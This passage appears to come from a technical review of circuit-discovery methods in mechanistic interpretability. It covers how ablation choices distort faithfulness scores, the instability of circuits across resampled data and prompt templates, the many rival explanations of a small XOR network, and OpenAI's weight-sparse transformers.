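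### Scores that depend on the ablation

Circuits traced in the original model avoid the problems of a stand-in model, but researchers still need a score to judge them, usually behavioural faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much this score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

Miller and colleagues retested the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of whole heads, the scores were much higher. The median score was well above 100% when they left only the circuit's own token positions intact, although this version of the test best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues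 described it. Editing every token position lowered the scores, as did using values from another prompt instead of averages. Depending on how these choices were combined, the score could be above 100% or below 0%.

The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

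A very bad score on one prompt is weak evidence against a circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured *unfaithfulness*, the distance between a circuit's score and the ideal value of 1. On one sentence it was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and around 80 for a larger circuit. The worst values came from prompts on which the full model barely changes its preference between the two answers, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Before that division, the gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

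The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection in this model carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, so the connection seems essential.

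An earlier evaluation defined the correct circuits by setting activations to zero, but the three search methods it tested replaced activations with those from another prompt, or approximated doing so. The methods appeared to miss parts of the circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work with connections and judged all three against the circuits defined by replacement. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

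For the Mary and John sentences, a circuit found by zeroing the activations outside it would have to include the components that make the model predict a name at all. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher specifies which was used.

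### Circuits that change with the data

A new sample of prompts can also produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that should come with a measure of uncertainty. They studied three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement, searched for a circuit each time, and compared the results using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

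Some of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. A search then keeps the highest-scoring connections, so small differences near the cutoff determine what appears in the diagram.

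The search settings also affect which circuit is found. On a task about predicting a later year, two configurations applied to the instruction-tuned Llama model found circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Each matched the full model on about 80% of prompts, so circuits can perform similarly while sharing few connections. The comparison is less informative for the other two tasks, where every circuit failed to match the model on roughly 70–80% of prompts, because poor circuits can be expected to vary with the settings.

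Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that instability alone doesn't prove that the evidence fits several circuits equally well. Some of the instability may be noise that better methods could remove. Wu, Tonin and Cevher removed some with a method called *conductance*, which weights each slope between the two prompts by how much the component's activation changes at that point, instead of weighting all the slopes equally as integrated gradients do.

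Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises steadily to 2 in the second half. The output equals the activation up to a maximum of 1, so it rises by 1. The slope of the output with respect to the activation is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 afterwards. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the activation's total change, which gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Conductance counts the slope only where the activation changes, which gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, the true change in the output. In tests on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits chosen by conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those chosen by integrated gradients, and often more.

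Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which is well above the average in their own experiments. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability, with an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds, though for image classifiers. A stable method can still repeat the same mistake. For example, integrated gradients would leave out B every time on the toy network with units A to D.

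Larger samples don't help if the model handles different wordings differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they used a circuit found on another sentence for a patch meant to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every way of wording the task.

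Circuits overlapped more in other experiments. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, although they did not paraphrase the agreement sentences. The agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues found for two sentence constructions also overlapped heavily. Those circuits came from other models and consisted of features instead of heads and MLP layers, so how well a circuit carries over to another template may depend on the model and the kind of component. Researchers who find a circuit on one template should still test it on others before calling it the model's circuit for the task.

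### Many explanations of one small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every circuit that passes a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with an MLP that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed. Of these subnetworks, 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

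They next tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that fits its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The same neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. This neuron is an OR gate if values above 0.25 count as "true", but an AND gate if only values above 0.75 do. There are also different ways to build XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

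The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. 159 matches passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

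When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, so a model that performs many tasks may allow fewer interpretations. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

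The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the uncertainty about how the intact network works. Running a subnetwork alone tests only whether it is sufficient, so a circuit that passes can include units that are normally inactive, like D in the toy network. Examining what each neuron contributes in the intact network could exclude some of the 85. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that edits the network.

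Méloux and colleagues consider one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. This reply is convincing when two explanations predict the same result for every edit, because choosing between them makes no practical difference. It doesn't apply to the XOR network with the CLT, where the two accounts predict different results from setting e to 0. If two circuits have passed the same tests, the useful next step is to look for an edit for which they predict different results.

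Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one extra node. Nobody has counted the rival explanations for a behaviour of a large language model, so we don't know whether there are more or fewer than in these experiments.

### Models trained to have small circuits

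Arora and colleagues trace a model's own neurons instead of using the stand-in, but their full circuits are too large to read easily. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained sparse transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to examine.

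The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. At the same accuracy, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with similar overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

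One circuit determines whether a model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates its type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total, few enough that a person can also check the ones the circuit doesn't use.

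Another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, passed a more demanding test. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with no nodes removed. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the circuit let them predict an error on inputs they hadn't used to identify the circuit.

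The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 post by Jacob Drori, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the models' computations. Sparse weights limit the possible routes, but the search still selects whichever nodes reproduce the answer, and the intact model may use those nodes differently.

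Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that models with sparse weights still use different circuits when the same task is worded with a different template. The circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, which may just mean that the models reuse the same components for more purposes. More favourably, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

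The main drawback is that, for a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at prediction, though easier to interpret. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues have not gotten beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a later post about the project, says that zero weights guarantee sparse interactions without interference, but at "a terrible cost".

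To apply the approach to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. Their results are preliminary. The sparse model is also once again a stand-in for the ordinary one, so a circuit found in it would need the same checks on the ordinary model as an attribution graph does.
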